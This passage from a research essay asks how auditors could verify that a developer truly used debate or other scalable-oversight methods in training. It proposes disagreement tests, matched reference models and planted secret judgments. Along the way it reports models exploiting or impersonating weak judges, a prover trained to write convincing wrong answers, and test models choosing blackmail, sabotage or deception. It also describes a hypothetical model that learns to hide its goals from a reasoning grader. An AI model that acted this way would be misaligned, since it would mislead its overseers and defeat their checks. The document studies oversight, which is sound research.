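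| Debate | Fewer wrong answers written to persuade the judge | One critique per answer, or a better ordinary judge | Debate verdicts that differ from an ordinary judge's, and the checkpoint from just before debate training |
| Rewards for reasoning steps | Fewer flawed steps, even in solutions with the right final answer | Fine-tuning on careful worked solutions | The scores for each step, and checkpoints from before and after |
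| Training for answers a weaker checker can verify | Accuracy rises and solutions stay easy to check | Fine-tuning on clear, correct solutions | The starting checkpoint, the checker and human graders |
| Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one | The stronger model repeats or exploits the weaker one's errors | Labels from another weak model with similar biases | The weak supervisor, and questions that it judges wrongly |

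There is good evidence that written principles can leave a distinctive sign in a model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a written specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their specifications differed. But this happened without any judge applying the specification to the models' answers.

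Developers may combine several ways of teaching the same principles. The pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trains the model on documents generated from a constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally with 60 steps of GRPO in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores answers against the constitution. If a software error disconnected the judge, the model would probably still follow the constitution fairly well. An auditor would need the checkpoint from just before the last stage to see what the judge added.

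For debate, the main evidence is that the model learned to impersonate the judge only when no critic was present, but the absence of such tricks is only a weak sign that debate was used. The critic's habits may be more useful, because the model Kenton and colleagues trained played both roles. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it had learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

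An auditor could ask checkpoints from before and after the claimed debate training to critique correct solutions, and count how often each concedes that the solution is correct. A sharp drop in concessions after training would be consistent with debate training, but fine-tuning on hostile critiques could also cause one. The test would also miss genuine debate training if the critic was a separate model.

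The evidence on rewards for reasoning steps is less direct, because the accidental grading of chains of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic did not score each step separately. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals the model's behavior stayed fairly constant. A small amount of grading may therefore leave no measurable sign. Larger amounts may not leave a consistent one either, since *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on damage to chains of thought as inconsistent.

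Tidy reasoning does not prove that a developer rewarded individual steps. Kenton and colleagues got numbered steps just by asking for them, and Redwood Research notes that training on final outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them. A better test would use solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step. In one example from Elasky and colleagues, a model got the right answer to an inequality problem but assumed the key claim without proving it, and the critic accepted this. A reward for correct answers would give that solution full marks, but a reward for sound steps should not. The auditor could check whether such solutions became less probable than fully argued ones.

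An early study of training for easily checked answers shows that a method can be genuinely applied and still leave ambiguous evidence. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They also trained a version only for correct answers, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging that version's solutions.

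Training with the small checker raised accuracy substantially, while the solutions stayed readable and were as easy to judge as the starting model's, but no easier. The sign of this method is therefore a substantial gain in accuracy without solutions becoming harder to check, rather than readability alone. Even a genuine application may not produce this sign. A checker with about a thousandth of the large model's pretraining compute worked well, but training with a checker as large as the model itself produced accurate solutions that were hard to read.

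This method could also leave a more distinctive trace. Kirchner and colleagues trained the same large model to write convincing wrong solutions when told to be "sneaky", so that the checker could learn from them. An auditor who knew the exact instruction could test whether the model still responds to it. Fine-tuning on clear solutions would not teach this skill, though a developer could remove it before release.

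Kenton and colleagues' experiments also show that high accuracy doesn't rule out weak-to-strong supervision. Their judge could solve only 66.7% of the held-out problems, but the models it supervised passed 72%. Weakening the judge further made the model learn to exploit it sooner. An auditor could check whether a model's errors match those of its claimed supervisor more closely than those of other weak models, but this test would fail if all the weak models shared a bias, such as favoring long answers.

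### Working through the debate example

Suppose a developer says it used debate verdicts to rank the pairs of answers it trained on, but an auditor suspects it used an ordinary preference model. The auditor applies both methods to new pairs and finds that they disagree on 8%. At that rate, only 400 of 5,000 pairs can help tell the two histories apart, because both methods would have pushed the model in the same direction on the rest.

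For each of the 400, the auditor uses checkpoints from just before and just after the preference stage to calculate the implied reward gap:

β × [Δ(debate's choice) − Δ(preference model's choice)]

Suppose training lowered the log-probability of debate's choice by 3 and that of the preference model's choice by 5. The gap is β × (−3 + 5) = 2β, which is positive, so training favored debate's choice even though both answers became less probable. The auditor needs only the sign, so β can remain unknown. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) calculates the same kind of gap for every pair in a dataset to choose training examples, so the calculation is practical on a large scale.

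The final model's probabilities alone would be poor evidence of whether an oversight method was genuinely applied. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely changes which of two responses a model is more likely to produce, so the final model's ranking of the two mostly reflects the starting model.

Training is imprecise, so a debate-trained model won't favor debate's choice on every new pair. Suppose reference models show that debate-trained models do so on 60% of disagreements and models trained on the ordinary judge's choices do so on 40%. The auditor could accept the developer's claim if the share is above 50%. The number of disagreements needed is about

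n = [2 × z × √(p × (1 − p)) / (p − q)]²

where p and q are the two expected shares, here 0.6 and 0.4, which must be equally far from 50%. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, z is 1.645, which gives 65 disagreements. Finding that many takes about 65 / 0.08 = 810 pairs. Smaller differences between the two kinds of model require many more:

| Expected shares | Disagreements (total pairs) for a 5% error rate | Disagreements (total pairs) for a 1% error rate |
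|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 65 (810) | 130 (1,600) |
| 55% and 45% | 270 (3,400) | 540 (6,700) |
| 52% and 48% | 1,700 (21,000) | 3,400 (42,000) |

Including the pairs on which the judges agree would only make the two kinds of model harder to tell apart. If both kinds follow the shared choice on 70% of those pairs, a debate-trained model agrees with debate on 69.2% of all pairs and the other model on 67.6%. Detecting this gap with a 5% error rate would take about 9,100 pairs instead of 810.

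Testing more pairs can't remove differences between training runs. If the true share for each kind of model varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the error rate can't fall below about 2% when the expected shares are 60% and 40%, or 16% when they are 55% and 45%. The auditor therefore needs several reference models of each kind to estimate both the expected share and the variation between runs.

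The 8% may also include random disagreements. A debate can end differently when the same models repeat it, and training can't teach a model to predict random outcomes. The auditor should have both judges repeat their decisions and keep only the pairs on which they consistently disagree. The developer may also have used a substitute that agrees with debate more often than an ordinary preference model does. If a judge who reads one critique disagrees with full debate on 1–6% of pairs, as Elasky and colleagues found, finding 65 disagreements would take between 1,100 and 6,500 pairs.

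The auditor also needs the judge the developer used, because the same kind of debate can correct opposite errors in different judges. When Elasky and colleagues added the critic's opening statement on programming problems, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points, while its rate of accepting right ones rose by only 1.8. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 had been too skeptical, and the same addition raised its rate of accepting right answers by 33.3 points. Debate training should therefore mainly make persuasive wrong answers less probable if Qwen is the judge, and right answers that look doubtful more probable if Claude is.

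If the test result supports the developer's claim, the debate verdicts probably influenced the model, but possibly only indirectly, since a model distilled from a debate-trained one could also pass.

### Whether good behavior spreads

An auditor who can't get the verdicts might instead look at how widely a model's good behavior extends. Training a model only to pass well-known tests should improve its behavior little elsewhere, while teaching it general principles should improve it more.

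Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. They used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data:

| Fine-tuning data | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | 3% |
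| About three times as much of that data | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma. This data contained 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of test-like scenarios. Training on either set reduced misbehavior on the tests to about the same level. But the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

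A good score on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence about how a developer trained its model. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) makes the related argument that evaluators should separately measure how well a model performs on cases like those in its training data and how broadly its safety training generalizes.

Broad generalization is weak evidence that an oversight method was applied, because varied training data can produce it without any particular judge. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, with no judge scoring the model's answers. In another experiment, Anthropic added tool descriptions to chat-based training exercises, and the model improved faster on the tests even though the tools didn't help with the tasks.

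Some results show that the source of judgments can matter. Fine-tuning on answers to the test-like scenarios reduced misbehavior to 15% when an AI judge with written instructions selected the answers, and worked even less well when Anthropic's ordinary preference model selected them. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. But both differences came from how the fine-tuning data was prepared, so they don't show that a judge used during reinforcement learning would leave the same sign.

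An auditor can check how broadly a model behaves well, mainly to find evidence against a developer's claim about training. If the developer says it trained the model on general principles, but the model behaves well only in situations resembling public tests, the claim is doubtful. Broad good behavior doesn't confirm the claim, because the developer may have used the stated oversight method or may have just trained the model on a few million tokens of good advice.

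### Training matched pairs

The disagreement test depends on reference models, ideally matched pairs. To make a pair, the developer or auditor would train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same questions and settings, and change only the judge.

The comparison by Kenton and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of debate. Both runs started from the same model and used the same judge, but the debate run had a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower training alone might delay the tricks that appeared in the run without a critic. An auditor using those models as references could mistake the effect of a low learning rate for the effect of debate.

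Another of their experiments suggests that learning rate isn't the whole explanation. With a weakened judge, the verdicts stayed accurate for longer when the generator could reply to the critic than when it couldn't. Both runs were debates, so they probably had the same learning rate. Still, a better control would be to train a model without a critic at the debate run's learning rate, then compare it with the debate model when the two are equally accurate.

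One pair of models isn't enough, because two training runs with the same judge would also differ somewhat. With three models of each kind, a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the debate-trained models above the others. With five of each kind, the chance falls to 1 in 252. An auditor who tries many measurements needs to test the best one on new models to confirm it.

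Ten full training runs of a leading model would be extremely expensive, and debate adds to the expense because it requires a critic and needs more training steps to reach its best accuracy. An auditor could use smaller models, but debate may leave different signs in larger ones. The pairs also need to cover several versions of debate, because a developer could genuinely use a version that the auditor never tested.

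Some differences between versions may not matter. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. After reinforcement learning, the critics behaved the same way under both instructions. Even generators told to give wrong answers eventually stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy. Matching the developer's rewards is therefore more important for reference models than matching its instructions.

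Developers can run such comparisons more easily than outsiders. After discovering that graders had seen its models' reasoning, OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its measure of how well the reasoning reveals behavior. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but says the comparison could miss a serious one. For example, if a model mentioned dangerous goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader penalized only those mentions, the model could learn to stop mentioning its goals without changing the overall measure.

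### Planting secret judgments

Matched pairs show what a method would do, but not whether it was connected to the reward in a particular run. An auditor could test the connection by planting judgments with no natural explanation and later looking for them in the model.

For example, the auditor could pick 20 harmless choices, such as whether instructions for tying a knot should begin with the materials or the knot's purpose. For each choice, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which version to favor, then plants many judgments favoring that version in the oversight process. After training, the auditor checks which version of each the model became more likely to produce. If the judgments never reached the reward, the model should match about 10 of the 20 coin tosses. The probability of matching 16 or more by luck is 0.6%.

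Where the auditor plants the judgments determines what the test can show. If the auditor changes the final verdicts, a match shows only that verdicts reached the model. The debates may have had no effect on those verdicts. To test the debates, the auditor should leave the judge unchanged and give the critic a secret reason to object to one version. The critic's preference can then reach the model only if its argument changes the verdict and the verdict changes the reward.

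A simpler version tests the reward without examining the trained model. To find out whether training accidentally grades a model's reasoning, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of training episodes and checking whether the reward changes. A developer claiming to use debate could replace the critic's argument with a weaker one and check that the reward does change. If it never does, the arguments aren't affecting it.

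Reading the data that the reward function receives would also catch large errors. The error that Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) affected about 8% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included an affected episode. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks. An earlier error affected under 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

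The main objection to planted judgments is that they require the developer's cooperation from the start, yet the people running the training must not be able to recognize them. A developer that could recognize them would need to run genuine debates only for those examples to pass the audit. The auditor can make the judgments harder to recognize by planting them in ordinary questions and keeping the list outside the company.

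Planted judgments can also leave no trace in the model even when the pipeline works. A reward model may fail to learn a rare preference, or later training may erase it, so the auditor needs a checkpoint from soon after the developer used the method. Stronger or more frequent judgments would be easier to detect, but they would leave the product with arbitrary habits. Trial runs could show how many planted examples the auditor needs before a missing preference counts as evidence against the developer.

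### How much behavior can reveal

An incident at Anthropic gives some reason to think that a model's behavior can reveal how it was trained. While testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model often complied when a system prompt asked for harmful behavior. In one test, a version of the model playing a shopping assistant searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. This behavior led Anthropic to discover that it had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts", as quoted in *notes on claude 4 system card*.

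But Anthropic could check its own records. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested an early version of the same model and reported high rates of deception and sabotage, which Anthropic attributed largely, but not entirely, to the model's excessive obedience to system prompts. An outsider who saw the same behavior could have proposed many explanations besides a missing dataset, and Anthropic itself didn't think the omission was the only cause.

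The accidental grading of reasoning supports the skeptical position, because OpenAI found its error in its training records, not in its models' behavior. Such mistakes still occur. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from Anthropic's August 2026 report, including further exposure of reasoning to graders and direct training on misaligned behavior.

These cases differ in how much the mistake removed from training. The missing dataset was the only one of its kind, so no other data made up for its absence. Quietly replacing debate with an ordinary preference model is more like the grading error, because the model still receives a plausible reward for every answer and only some of the scores change. Auditors should therefore expect to notice the omission of a whole kind of training more often than the substitution of one judge for another.

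An auditor could in principle detect a substitution, and could get useful evidence about the judge with a few hundred real disagreements, the right checkpoints and good reference models. But a developer willing to supply all of these could usually supply its training records too. The records would show which judge produced each score and how much that score counted toward the reward, whereas the weights reflect only the effect of the scores.
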